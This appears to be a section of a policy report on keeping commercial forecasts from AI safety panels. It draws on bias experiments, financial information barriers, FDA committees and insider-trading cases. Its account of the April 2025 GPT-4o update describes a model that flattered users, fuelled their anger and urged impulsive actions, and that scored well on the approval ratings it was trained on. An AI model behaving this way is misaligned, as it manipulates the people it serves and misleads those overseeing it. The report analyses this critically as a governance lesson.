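Giving a panel real authority also makes the other safeguards more important. A developer has little reason to fill a council with friends if it can ignore the council, but a strong reason once the council can block a release. Bias in the members' estimates does more damage when their estimates decide the outcome. In the example of the 100 dangerous models, withholding forecasts prevented only two releases when the company usually ignored the panel, and 20 when it always obeyed. Blinding would therefore be more useful for OpenAI's SSC than for its well-being council,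 although the SSC's access to the PBC's board meetings makes it much harder to blind.

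## Does knowing the commercial stakes change expert judgement?

The case for hiding revenue forecasts from a safety panel depends on the assumption that members who see a forecast will interpret the same test results differently from members who don't. Psychologists and economists have tested similar assumptions for decades by giving people identical evidence and giving some of them a reason to prefer one conclusion, usually a client or a side in a dispute. Withholding a forecast hides only the amount of money at stake, so these experiments are better evidence about bias in general than about the effect of forecasts.

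### Experts who know whose side they are on

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from the same case files, but led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). The researchers recruited experienced practitioners by offering a two-day workshop on the tests used in the assessments in exchange for paid consulting (Association for Psychological Science, *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*).

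Each expert scored four real offenders on two standard risk scales. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them rated the offenders as more dangerous than did those who thought the defence had. The difference was much larger on the more subjective scale, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. This fits Dror's argument about discretion and suggests that a panel's count of how often a safeguard failed should be fairly safe from bias.

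In one respect, this experiment is the closest to a safety panel, because the participants were practising experts who believed their reports were for a real client. Random assignment also rules out the possibility that prosecutors had picked harsher experts. But the opposing sides in a criminal trial each openly want a particular answer, whereas a developer officially wants its panel to find the truth, so panel members may feel less pressure to please it.

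Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found a smaller effect among 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounting 29% of the time and the investor's auditors 21% of the time, a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations. The difference between the values the two groups put on the disputed items was not statistically significant.

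A gap that size would lead a safety panel to approve eight more of every 100 borderline releases. The auditors had no real client and nobody asked them to justify their answers, so the effect might be larger in practice. It might also be smaller, since a real auditor who approves bad accounts can be sued.

Experts who know the stakes may instead become harsher. The auditors rejected the company's accounting nearly three quarters of the time, although real auditors approve the vast majority of accounts. Moore and his colleagues had deliberately chosen aggressive accounting for the cases, but they also thought the auditors were unusually suspicious, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. If so, people alert to commercial pressure may become stricter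 overall and still favour their own client. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment had no unsuspecting group for comparison.

### The amount of money

A second experiment by Moore and colleagues is closer to the question of forecasts because it varied pay. In groups of four, 112 members of the public negotiated the sale of a fictional company. Each group had a buyer and a seller, each advised by their own agent. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter their own valuations of the company. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and agents could earn an extra $3 if their valuation was within $3 million of that figure.

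On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap is more than half of the professors' valuation, or about 1.2 standard deviations. No client would see these figures and the agents had a reason to be accurate, so they probably believed what they wrote.

The gap between buyers' and sellers' agents did not differ significantly between the three ways they were paid. Some agents received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price moved in their client's favour, and a third group received $3 plus up to $10 that the client could award afterwards as "future business".

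If the same were true of safety panels, withholding forecasts would achieve little, because the bias would come almost entirely from working for the developer, which every member knows about. But the experiment had only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, or about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also only a few dollars, and people may react differently to a delay that costs $15 million, or to losing a contract worth $500,000 a year. And the money went to the agents themselves, whereas a revenue forecast describes somebody else's money unless the panel member owns shares.

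A third experiment kept pay fixed and varied how well another 56 agents knew their clients. The sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). A few minutes of friendly conversation with the client had no significant effect. Agents who never met their client erred by $1.4 million in the client's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but a difference this large could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.11). Researchers could usefully check whether outside reviewers judge a model more strictly if they never meet the product team.

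The agents knew that their role had affected them, but greatly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, when they were $4.2 million below the professors. In the third, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were. Dror's "bias blind spot" therefore seems to be partial. A panel member might sincerely admit that the forecast had some influence and still be unable to correct for it.

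### Learning the stakes before or after judging

Sequential disclosure depends on the idea that people who judge the evidence before learning the stakes will be less biased than people who learn the stakes first. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) tested this idea with a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, predicted how much a judge had awarded, said what a neutral person would consider fair, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. If they failed, they had to accept the judge's award, which was $30,560, and pay legal costs.

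Some participants learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before reading the testimony, while others learned it only after reading everything and writing down their predictions. In his lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) explains that the study was designed this way because it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. Pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle more often. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis allowed for differences in their perceptions of the case, which suggests that biased reading caused the failures.

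Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found that participants who learned their role early were again less likely to settle. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and their Bayesian analysis, which weighs competing explanations against the data, gave most of the credibility to there being no effect. They attribute the smaller effect to the tightly controlled setting and consider the replication a success, though a sceptic could reasonably call it a failure.

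A follow-up using the same lawsuit shows how far apart people can be when they know their side from the start. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) studied 98 business students in 49 pairs, all of whom learned their roles before reading the case. In the 26 pairs that received no further help, the motorcyclists' predictions of the award averaged $21,783 higher than the drivers', and nine pairs (35%) failed to settle. The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their gap was $4,676, and one pair (4%) failed to settle. With so few pairs, the true benefit of listing weaknesses could be a good deal smaller.

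This remedy could help panels whose members cannot avoid seeing the forecasts, such as OpenAI's SSC. Before writing down a probability, each member would list reasons why the model might be more dangerous than the tests suggest. When negotiators on opposite sides do this, their judgements shift in opposite directions, but a panel that lists only dangers might become too cautious. Members should therefore also list reasons why the model might be safer than the tests suggest.

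Recording a judgement early made no significant difference in the auditors' experiment, where all the auditors had already read who had hired them. Half of them decided on the right accounting for themselves before saying whether they accepted the company's version, and the other half answered in the reverse order. Sequential disclosure may likewise make no difference for panel members who have already heard the figures at a board meeting.

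### Asking people to be neutral

Under an exclusion rule, people who know a fact must judge as if they didn't. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested a mild version of this on 391 law students, who were randomly assigned to act as the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or a justice in mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. Afterwards, the students predicted who would win. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a government win, compared with less than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. Most of the students had received their roles no more than about 40 minutes earlier.

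In the last two semesters, half the students saw a reminder, before they made their prediction, that they had been acting as advocates. It asked for their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The reminder had no detectable effect. OpenAI's exclusion rule is a much stronger measure than a written reminder, but it could still fail if the forecast has already changed what a director believes about the risk.

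Paying people to be accurate doesn't solve the problem either. Engel and Glöckner (2013), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, gave people the role of prosecutor or defence lawyer, then asked them to predict the court's ruling. They remained biased after leaving the role, even when they expected a large payment for a correct prediction. Warnings may also fail. Babcock and colleagues report that when they told negotiators about the bias in earlier research, the negotiators expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

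Experience offers no obvious protection. The number of years the auditors had worked did not affect their answers. *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995) found that people were over-optimistic about a legal outcome only when they had a lot of experience in the role they were assigned. A former technology executive on a safety panel might therefore slip into the developer's point of view more easily than an outsider, though a study of legal disputes can't support a firm conclusion about executives.

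These people had all taken a side, and most had argued for it, whereas a panel member who reads a commercial forecast has not taken a side. In Spamann's experiment, the students who played justices heard both lawyers, and their predictions fell between those of the two sides. Panel members are probably more like the justices than the lawyers, unless the developer expects them to defend the launch in public or to other directors.

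### When experts declare a conflict

Disclosing that panel members saw the forecast, so that readers can make allowances, could make things worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people who knew about an adviser's conflict of interest still did not discount the advice enough, and that advisers became more biased once they had disclosed the conflict. The advisers exaggerated further because they expected their audience to discount what they said, and they felt freer to do so because they had given fair warning.

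Suppose a panel member who wants a release believes the risk is 2% but plans to report 1.5%. If the panel's report will disclose that the member has seen the forecast, the member may expect readers to adjust the figure upward, and so lower it to 1%. If readers then add only 0.25 percentage points, they end up at 1.25%, which is further from the member's real estimate than the 1.5% they would have accepted without the disclosure.

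In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers tested the advisers' two motives in further experiments and found that both can make advice more biased. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers with a reputation to protect told clients about the value of jars of coins. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

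Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review the disagreement and note that feedback, penalties and professional norms may reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain worked on the original studies, so he is also defending his own findings.

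On most AI panels, the staff who present the product are best placed to exploit a disclosure, because they may gain directly from a launch. An outside expert with no shares and a fixed fee has much less reason to exaggerate. The panel should still record who saw the forecasts, mainly so that an auditor or a second expert can ask for a fresh estimate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a release in which encouraging product data outweighed experts' doubts. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, raising concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500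 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery.

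Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, despite the good test results. It chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

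The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

These were product metrics, not commercial forecasts. They recorded how a sample of users had reacted to the model, and OpenAI's account does not mention any revenue estimate. The people who weighed them were deciding inside the company whether to launch the model, not sitting on a separate safety panel. It was also legitimate to consider the metrics, since it matters whether users find a product helpful.

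There is also no sign that the numbers changed the testers' minds. OpenAI normally runs its A/B tests after its safety checks, so the testers may have formed their impressions before the results existed. The testers noticed a problem, but the decision-makers gave it too little weight, and blinding the testers would not have helped with that. The launch is better evidence that people who see an encouraging number may let it override a vague warning, even one from experts they trust.

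The A/B test was also weak because OpenAI looks at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such tests, and it had used ratings of this kind as one of the signals for training the update. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on them, so the fault itself partly explained the good results. In its first statement, OpenAI accepted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A usage forecast based on the same data could mislead a safety panel in the same way, because it would rise as the model became better at making people dependent on it.

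OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is based on impressions and the A/B tests look good. It wrote its account a week after the release, when the outcome was known, so hindsight may have made the testers' remarks look more significant than they did at the time. Testers who interact with every new model probably often find something slightly off. Judging whether OpenAI generally gives such warnings too little weight also requires knowing how often they are false alarms.

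### A test that would answer the question

None of these experiments showed revenue forecasts to people judging the safety of an AI system. A randomised trial could do so fairly cheaply. Researchers would recruit people who evaluate AI models for a living and give them realistic files on fictional releases, each with test results, a description of the safeguards and a log of past incidents. The covering memo would contain the commercial facts. Each reviewer would estimate the probability and severity of a specified harm, list conditions for release and say whether to release the model.

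The trial could use five groups:

| Group | What the covering memo contains | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| No figure | The launch date and some neutral facts about the company | How reviewers judge when they know only that delay is costly |
| Small stakes | The same, plus a delay cost of $100,000 a month | Whether seeing any figure changes the estimate |
| Large stakes | The same, with a delay cost of $100 million a month | Whether the size of the figure matters |
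| Large stakes, shown late | The $100 million figure, but only after reviewers have recorded an estimate that they may then revise | Whether sequential disclosure reduces any bias |
| Large stakes with an exclusion rule | The $100 million figure and an instruction to give it no weight | Whether people can obey the rule |

Every group would know that the developer was the client. Every memo would also have to give the same expected number of users. Otherwise, a reviewer who saw the larger revenue figure could reasonably infer that more people would use the model and therefore estimate greater total harm.

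The researchers should plant a serious flaw in the evidence for some of the models, check it with specialists, and use sound models for the rest. If reviewers who see the large figure miss more flaws, the forecast has made them too lenient, and if they raise more false alarms about the sound models, it has made them too harsh. Without known answers, a difference between the groups would prove that somebody was biased, as Spamann says of his law students, but it wouldn't show who was.

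The trial would have to be large enough to detect a shift that could change a decision. In the hypothetical case of the month-long fix, the panel's honest estimate was 2% and the threshold was 1.5%, so a fall of a quarter is enough. For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of reviewers needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²,

where *d* is the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation of the estimates. Because estimates of rare events vary by multiples, it makes sense to compare their logarithms. If the standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 2.7, a fall from 2% to 1.5% gives a *d* of about 0.29. Each group would then need 190 reviewers, or 950 in all, which is probably more qualified people than anyone could recruit.

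The trial could be smaller if each reviewer judged several files. For example, each could read eight, four with small stakes and four with large ones, in random combinations. Strict reviewers would be strict in both conditions, so differences in strictness would cancel out. If those differences account for half the variation in the estimates, and the forecast affects everyone about equally, roughly 25 reviewers would be enough for this one comparison. However, reviewers who see the cost of delay change from file to file may guess the trial's purpose and become more careful than usual. The researchers could reduce this risk by also varying other details in the memos and leaving the word "bias" off the consent form.

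Reviewers may also behave differently when no launch depends on them, so a developer with ten outside reviewers could run the experiment on its real releases. For each release, it would randomly choose five reviewers to see the forecast before recording an estimate and show it to the other five afterwards. Reviewers would have to work separately until all had recorded their estimates. All ten would see the same information before the final discussion, so the developer would give up very little. Several developers could pool their results to reach a useful sample sooner.

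## Have information barriers worked in finance and medicine?

Banks, credit-rating agencies and drug regulators have tried to separate the people who make a judgement from the people who profit from it. Inspectors and economists have studied the results for more than twenty years. Their findings show how well these barriers work when real money depends on them, which a laboratory experiment can't show.

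### Stock analysts and investment bankers

A large investment bank may employ both analysts, who tell investors which shares to buy, and bankers, who earn fees by helping the same companies sell shares or merge. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, describes how bankers in the late 1990s evaluated analysts' work, influenced their pay and implicitly promised clients favourable research.

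In December 1999, Merrill Lynch analyst Henry Blodget set a price target of $300 for shares in the internet company CMGI, which were trading at $120–160. CMGI was a regular source of banking fees. Blodget wrote in an internal email, "This is going all the way to 5", according to IR Impact's *Behind enemy lines* (2002). By June 2002 the shares cost less than a dollar.

Ten banks settled with federal and state regulators in April 2003, and two more followed in 2004. The first ten agreed to pay about $1.4 billion without admitting or denying the charges. *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and other regulators, sets out the terms of this Global Research Analyst Settlement. Analysts and bankers had to work in physically separate departments. Bankers could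 no longer influence what analysts were paid or which companies analysts covered, and analysts could no longer help to win banking business. An SEC fact sheet adds that the two departments needed separate managers, lawyers and budgets. Most conversations between them had to stop, but analysts could still help the bank to vet deals.

Analysts still knew their employer's interests after the settlement. They knew who the bank's main clients were, and every report had to carry a warning that the bank did business with the companies it covered. The barriers mainly removed the bankers' power to reward or punish an analyst, so their record is better evidence about relieving pressure on a safety panel than about hiding a forecast from it.

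### What happened to the recommendations

Analysts became less optimistic. At one point before the reforms, they issued 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell". By June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1, according to one of ten studies that GAO reviewed. But the ratio had been falling since mid-2000, before any of the new rules took effect, and the dot-com crash gave analysts other reasons to be pessimistic.

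A better test is whether analysts still favoured their own bank's clients. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that analysts whose employer had a banking relationship with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but were still reluctant to issue a pessimistic recommendation. An analyst could apparently still protect a client by saying "hold" instead of "sell". A safety panel under pressure could similarly call a test result "inconclusive".

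Kadan and colleagues also found that recommendations became less informative overall. Positive ones became more informative, but neutral and negative ones became less informative and more common. Many banks had replaced a five-grade scale with a three-grade one, which may explain part of the loss. Analysts may also have lost useful knowledge when they stopped talking to bankers. The other evidence on quality is mixed. Of the four studies of investor reactions in GAO's review, three found that recommendations had become less informative or stayed about the same, and one found that the market reacted more strongly to them. Officials at one investment firm told GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better.

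Separation worked much better at the banks that regulators had punished. In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, Larocque (2017) describes her study with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller of stock recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They compared each recommendation with the median for the same share to test whether analysts with a banking connection were more generous. At the 12 banks in the regulators' settlement, this bias fell by as much as 81% and had disappeared by the end of the period. It stayed strong at other large banks, which were not part of the settlement but had to follow new industry-wide rules.

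The timing suggests that the punished banks changed how they hired and trained people. The remaining bias at those banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, and their replacements showed none. At the other banks, new analysts were biased too. Because the same 12 banks experienced stricter barriers, a public scandal and a large penalty, the study cannot separate the effects of each. But it gives little support to the idea that a developer can improve a panel's judgement just by writing and circulating an information policy.

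### How people got round the barriers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's own regulator, inspects banks for compliance. From 2005 to 2010 it conducted 791 examinations that covered its research rules and found deficiencies in 309 (39%). According to GAO, most were minor, such as a missing disclosure, and FINRA referred 38 for disciplinary action. Examiners also made 36 visits to check compliance with the settlement and found problems on eight. One bank told them that its firewall had failed to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers for nearly nine months.

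An investor group told GAO that inspectors can test a firewall but can't monitor what colleagues say to each other outside the office. Other critics pointed out that an analyst's pay may still depend on the bank's total profits, which include its banking fees. Employees of an AI developer who sit on its internal safety panel have the same conflict of interest if they own shares in the company.

The planned stock-market listing of the retailer Toys "R" Us, which never went ahead, shows how a client can break the barrier between a bank's analysts and its bankers. In 2010 the company invited ten banks to compete for the work. It asked each bank's analyst to present separately so that it could check whether the analyst and the bankers agreed on its value. Davis Polk's *FINRA Settles with Wall Street Banks* (2014) notes that no analyst attended the bankers' pitch meetings. FINRA still found that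 the banks had used their analysts to solicit business and had offered favourable research, and it fined them $43.5 million in total.

An AI developer could likewise ask several outside evaluators for a "preliminary view" of its safeguards before awarding a contract, then hire the one whose view it liked best. Assigning evaluators at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would prevent this.

### The settlement's end

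In December 2025 the SEC consented to end the special restrictions on the settling banks (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a federal court has since approved the change. The banks now follow the same regulation as other firms, FINRA's Rule 2241, which dates from 2015.

FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* keeps most of the structure. Bankers may not review a report before publication, supervise analysts or influence their pay. Analysts may not take part in pitches, and a bank may not retaliate against one who writes an unfavourable report. Banks must also set up "information barriers or other institutional safeguards" to protect analysts from pressure, but they can choose the form. The settlement had required a lawyer or compliance officer to chaperone many conversations. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major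 Banks* (2025) lists some contacts that the banks considered harmless, such as a banker silently listening to an analyst's call with a company's management.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, warned that analysts might become corrupt again without the chaperones. Cook, FINRA's chief executive, disagrees. In *Time to Move On*, he argues that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 further firms and is stricter than the settlement in some respects. He also makes the fair point that the settlement failed to stop several of the original banks from breaking the rules over Toys "R" Us. But FINRA's claim that industry-wide rules are enough is hard to reconcile with Larocque's finding that earlier industry-wide rules largely failed at large banks outside the settlement. Her data end in 2009, six years before Rule 2241, so they cannot show whether that rule is enough.

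### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and in most cases the borrower pays for the rating. Outside AI evaluators also depend on the companies they judge, so rating agencies are a closer comparison for them than stock analysts are. In 2014, on instructions from Congress, the SEC amended its Rule 17g-5 to prohibit an agency from issuing a rating if someone who helps to determine it also takes part in sales or marketing, or is influenced by sales or marketing considerations.

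The second part of that prohibition, like OpenAI's exclusion rule, concerns what affects a person's judgement. The SEC has proved breaches from emails and job duties, without needing direct evidence of what anyone was thinking. The agency's first case under its rule, in May 2020, ended with a $3.5 million fine for Morningstar's rating business, according to the law firm King & Spalding. An SEC official told CFO Dive that Morningstar had sometimes enlisted its analysts in business development.

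A case against S&P Global Ratings is more instructive because its staff had followed the company's procedure. S&P's analysts had given a customer preliminary feedback on a transaction, but the feedback contained a calculation error. Commercial staff then pressed the analysts to produce a rating consistent with that feedback, sending their emails through the compliance department as S&P required. The SEC still found that the emails were so numerous, urgent and close together that the commercial staff had become participants in the rating while influenced by sales considerations. S&P paid $2.5 million in November 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Fines S&P Global Ratings $2.5M Over Conflicts of Interest* (2022).

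S&P's compliance department simply forwarded the messages it received. A gatekeeper for a safety panel would need to remove commercial remarks from messages before passing them on, and have the power to stop product staff from sending ten urgent messages in an afternoon.

Rule 17g-5 also bars an agency from rating a client that provided 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC took action against a rating agency and its chief executive partly over a client above that limit, according to FindKnowDo's *Credit Rating Agency Settles SEC Charges for Conflict of Interest Violations*. An AI evaluator that charged every client the same fee would need at least eleven clients to comply. There may not be eleven developers of advanced models willing to pay for thorough evaluations, so a strict 10% limit would probably put evaluators out of business or push them towards public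 funding. The SEC provided an exemption from its 2014 prohibition for small agencies, which may have too few employees to keep analysts and sales staff apart. Many AI evaluators would have the same difficulty.

These cases show that the SEC can catch and punish breaches, but not how many it misses or whether ratings became more accurate. An agency's analysts still know that the borrower is paying it.

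### The FDA's advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult questions about drugs and medical devices. The committees usually meet in public, and the agency follows their advice more often than not, though it doesn't have to. Like Britain's medicines regulator, the FDA judges whether a product is safe and effective without considering its price.

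Companies often help keep price out of drug reviews by announcing it only after approval. Biogen did this with its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. When a committee considered the drug in November 2020, nobody outside the company knew it would charge about $56,000 a year. An AI developer could similarly leave a model's price undecided until the safety panel had finished, although it would probably still have an internal revenue forecast.

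FDA committee members may see confidential business information, such as manufacturing methods, if they need it to judge the product, but they must keep it secret. The FDA removes this information from the papers it publishes and can close part of a meeting to the public so that members can discuss it. An AI developer could show a safety panel its training methods on the same terms.

The rules on members' own financial interests are stricter. American criminal law generally forbids members to take part in matters that would affect their finances, or those of a spouse or employer, unless an exemption applies or the agency grants a waiver because it needs their expertise. Such conflicts used to be common. Peter Lurie and colleagues found that at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of 221 drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. Excluding those people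 would not have changed the result of any vote in the study.

A later analysis by the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with a financial interest only in the company under review had about one and a half times the odds of voting for its product, compared with members who had no ties. Members with interests in both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias towards it. Companies may hire experts who already like their products, so the analysis does not prove that ties change votes. Even so, the result suggests that an AI panel should worry more about a member who consults for one developer than about one who consults for five.

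The FDA also asks members to vote at the same moment, usually by pressing a button, so that nobody can copy a senior colleague. Each member then explains their vote aloud. A safety panel could easily do the same.

In 2023 the FDA announced a Digital Health Advisory Committee, the nearest American equivalent to a public safety panel for AI. It discussed medical devices that use generative AI at its first meeting in November 2024, and AI devices for mental health a year later. It advised on how to assess such devices in general and did not vote on whether to approve a particular company's product. The committee is therefore a useful model for public discussion, but it provides little evidence about how members behave when a product's launch depends on their advice. A device maker may also build on another company's model and know little about how that company trained it, so the file that reaches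 the FDA may be incomplete even if the device maker is honest.

### When the committee moves the market

The FDA published favourable briefing papers on Biogen's drug aducanumab on 4 November 2020, two days before the advisory committee met. Biogen's shares rose 44% that day, adding about $17 billion to the company's value, so any committee member who read the news knew roughly what investors thought approval was worth. The members still voted overwhelmingly against the company's evidence, and the shares fell 28% when trading resumed after the weekend. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three members resigned in protest.

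The effect can be larger for small companies. In July 2010 a committee voted against the obesity drug Qnexa, and shares in its maker, Vivus, lost more than half their value the next day. Another committee backed the drug in February 2012, and the shares rose by more than three quarters. These are extreme cases, but they show that anyone who learns a committee's verdict early could make a lot of money.

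A simple calculation shows why. Suppose investors would value a listed AI developer at *V* if its next model came out on time, and at *V* − *D* if a safety panel delayed it. If they put the chance of a delay at *q*, the company is worth roughly

*V* − *q* × *D*

before the panel reports. A delay then reduces its value by (1 − *q*) × *D*. If *V* is $500 billion, *D* is $20 billion and *q* is 10%, the company is worth $498 billion beforehand and $480 billion afterwards. The $18 billion fall would be only $10 billion if investors had thought a delay as likely as not. A panel that almost never objects will therefore cause the biggest shock when it does, and its members will know that the newspapers may blame them for it.

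If a developer is listed on a stock exchange, the case for hiding its commercial forecasts from the panel is also weaker. A listed company reports its revenue every quarter, stock analysts publish their own forecasts, and the share price reacts to rumours of delays. A gatekeeper could still withhold the developer's internal figures, but panel members would have public estimates of the same figures.

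### Which companies' shares are at stake

At the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, though the press had reported that both were preparing for possible listings. A company about to list has a strong reason to want a favourable safety verdict before it sells shares. If the verdict is bad, American law may require the company to warn investors in the prospectus.

The problem also exists before a developer goes public. Employees and investors trade shares in private companies, and people use prediction markets to bet on when AI models will be released. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, and Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, so a verdict on either developer could affect publicly traded companies. Investors react to faults in AI products. In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in value in a day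 after an advertisement showed Google's chatbot giving a wrong answer.

A trading ban that covers only the developer's shares would leave a large gap. In 2024 a California jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug company executive, liable for insider trading after he learned that his employer was about to be sold and bought options in a similar firm whose shares were likely to rise on the news. Panel members could likewise buy shares in a rival before the panel announced a delay.

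### Trading bans, timed publication and halts

American law forbids people to trade on important unpublished information if they have a duty to keep it confidential, but panels should not rely on members to work out when this applies. FINRA's Rule 2241 is a clearer model. It requires banks to prevent analysts, their supervisors and anyone else who can influence a report from trading profitably on its content or timing before its readers have had a chance to act. An AI panel should similarly ban members, their households, the gatekeeper and the secretary from trading in the securities of the developer and its main investors, suppliers and competitors.

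People can sell confidential information without owning any shares. Sidney Gilman, a neurologist, chaired the committee that monitored safety in a trial of another Alzheimer's drug. He passed confidential results to a hedge fund trader who was paying him for consultations, and the fund made profits and avoided losses of about $275 million in 2008. Public officials and institutions can misuse such information too. Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, used an internal database to trade ahead of the agency's decisions and made more than $3.7 million before he went to prison. GAO describes a 2010 case in which the SEC alleged that a firm had failed to stop its investment subsidiary from misusing unpublished research, such as forthcoming changes in price targets.

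The best protection is to shorten the time between a verdict and its publication, because every extra day gives more people a chance to trade on it or leak it. A panel could vote after the stock market closes and publish the result before it reopens. It should also fix the publication date in advance, because if reviews normally take two weeks and one takes five, investors will guess that something is wrong.

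This is harder for a committee that works like OpenAI's. Its chair testified that requests for more data had often delayed a model before any final review. Such a request could move a share price as much as a formal objection would, but there is no vote to announce. A listed developer would need a rule for deciding when a postponed review is significant enough to announce, and someone other than the product manager should apply it.

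Stock exchanges can halt trading in a share while important news is coming out, as Nasdaq did with Biogen on the day the committee met. This gives investors time to read the decision before anyone can trade on it. But a halt can't undo trades that insiders made the day before, and it doesn't normally cover shares in the company's partners or rivals. Panel members can also still predict how far the price will eventually fall, and might be influenced by it.

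### How AI differs

| Setting | Who inspects | Evidence | Are the stakes already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment research | FINRA and the SEC | Audited company accounts, plus the analyst's own research | Largely. Analysts know the bank's main clients, but a future deal may be secret. |
| Credit ratings | The SEC | Company accounts and the agency's published methods | Partly. Analysts know that the borrower pays, but may not know how much. |
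| FDA committees | The FDA, which checks the company's data itself | An application in a standard format, built around clinical trials | Often. The price may be undecided, but investors forecast sales. |
| AI safety panels | The EU's AI Office can investigate; the United States has no close equivalent | Tests that the developer largely chooses | Partly for a private developer, and mostly for a listed one. |

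The most important difference is that a safety panel has no inspector. The worst failures in finance became known because regulators could demand emails, or because banks expected to be caught and reported themselves. A panel that keeps forecasts out of its papers has no comparable way to discover that a product manager has been mentioning them to members in conversation. The White House Accord's auditors could check, but only if their contracts let them read messages between the developer's staff and the panel.

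The evidence is also easier to manipulate without a standard file. An FDA committee can compare the company's account of a trial with one written by the agency's own scientists. In the aducanumab case, members could read an FDA statistician's objections to the favourable assessment. Most AI panels receive only the test results as described by the company that wants to launch. Until a regulator can write a second account, a panel could use part of its budget to hire an outside team to repeat a few of the most important tests.

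Finance offers a substitute for a permanent inspector. Under the 2003 settlement, each bank had to hire an independent monitor, who began a review eighteen months after the court judgment and sent a written report to the regulators. The monitors looked at offices, read documents and interviewed managers. They all concluded that the barriers were generally working, but the banks were paying them. An AI developer could accept the same kind of review, with a public body choosing the monitor and the developer paying for it.

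## How advice and evidence come to be withheld

A safety panel depends on the developer for evidence and may not be free to publish its advice. Useful advice about an AI release can be lost in three ways. The developer may withhold safety evidence from the panel by calling it commercially sensitive. Members may see the evidence but soften their advice, or keep quiet, because they foresee harm to the business. Or they may give sound advice that stays inside the company, as the objections of OpenAI's well-being council did until a newspaper reported them. Keeping commercial forecasts from members should make them less likely to soften their advice, though not in every case. It could also make it easier for the developer to withhold evidence, and it would do little to get advice published.

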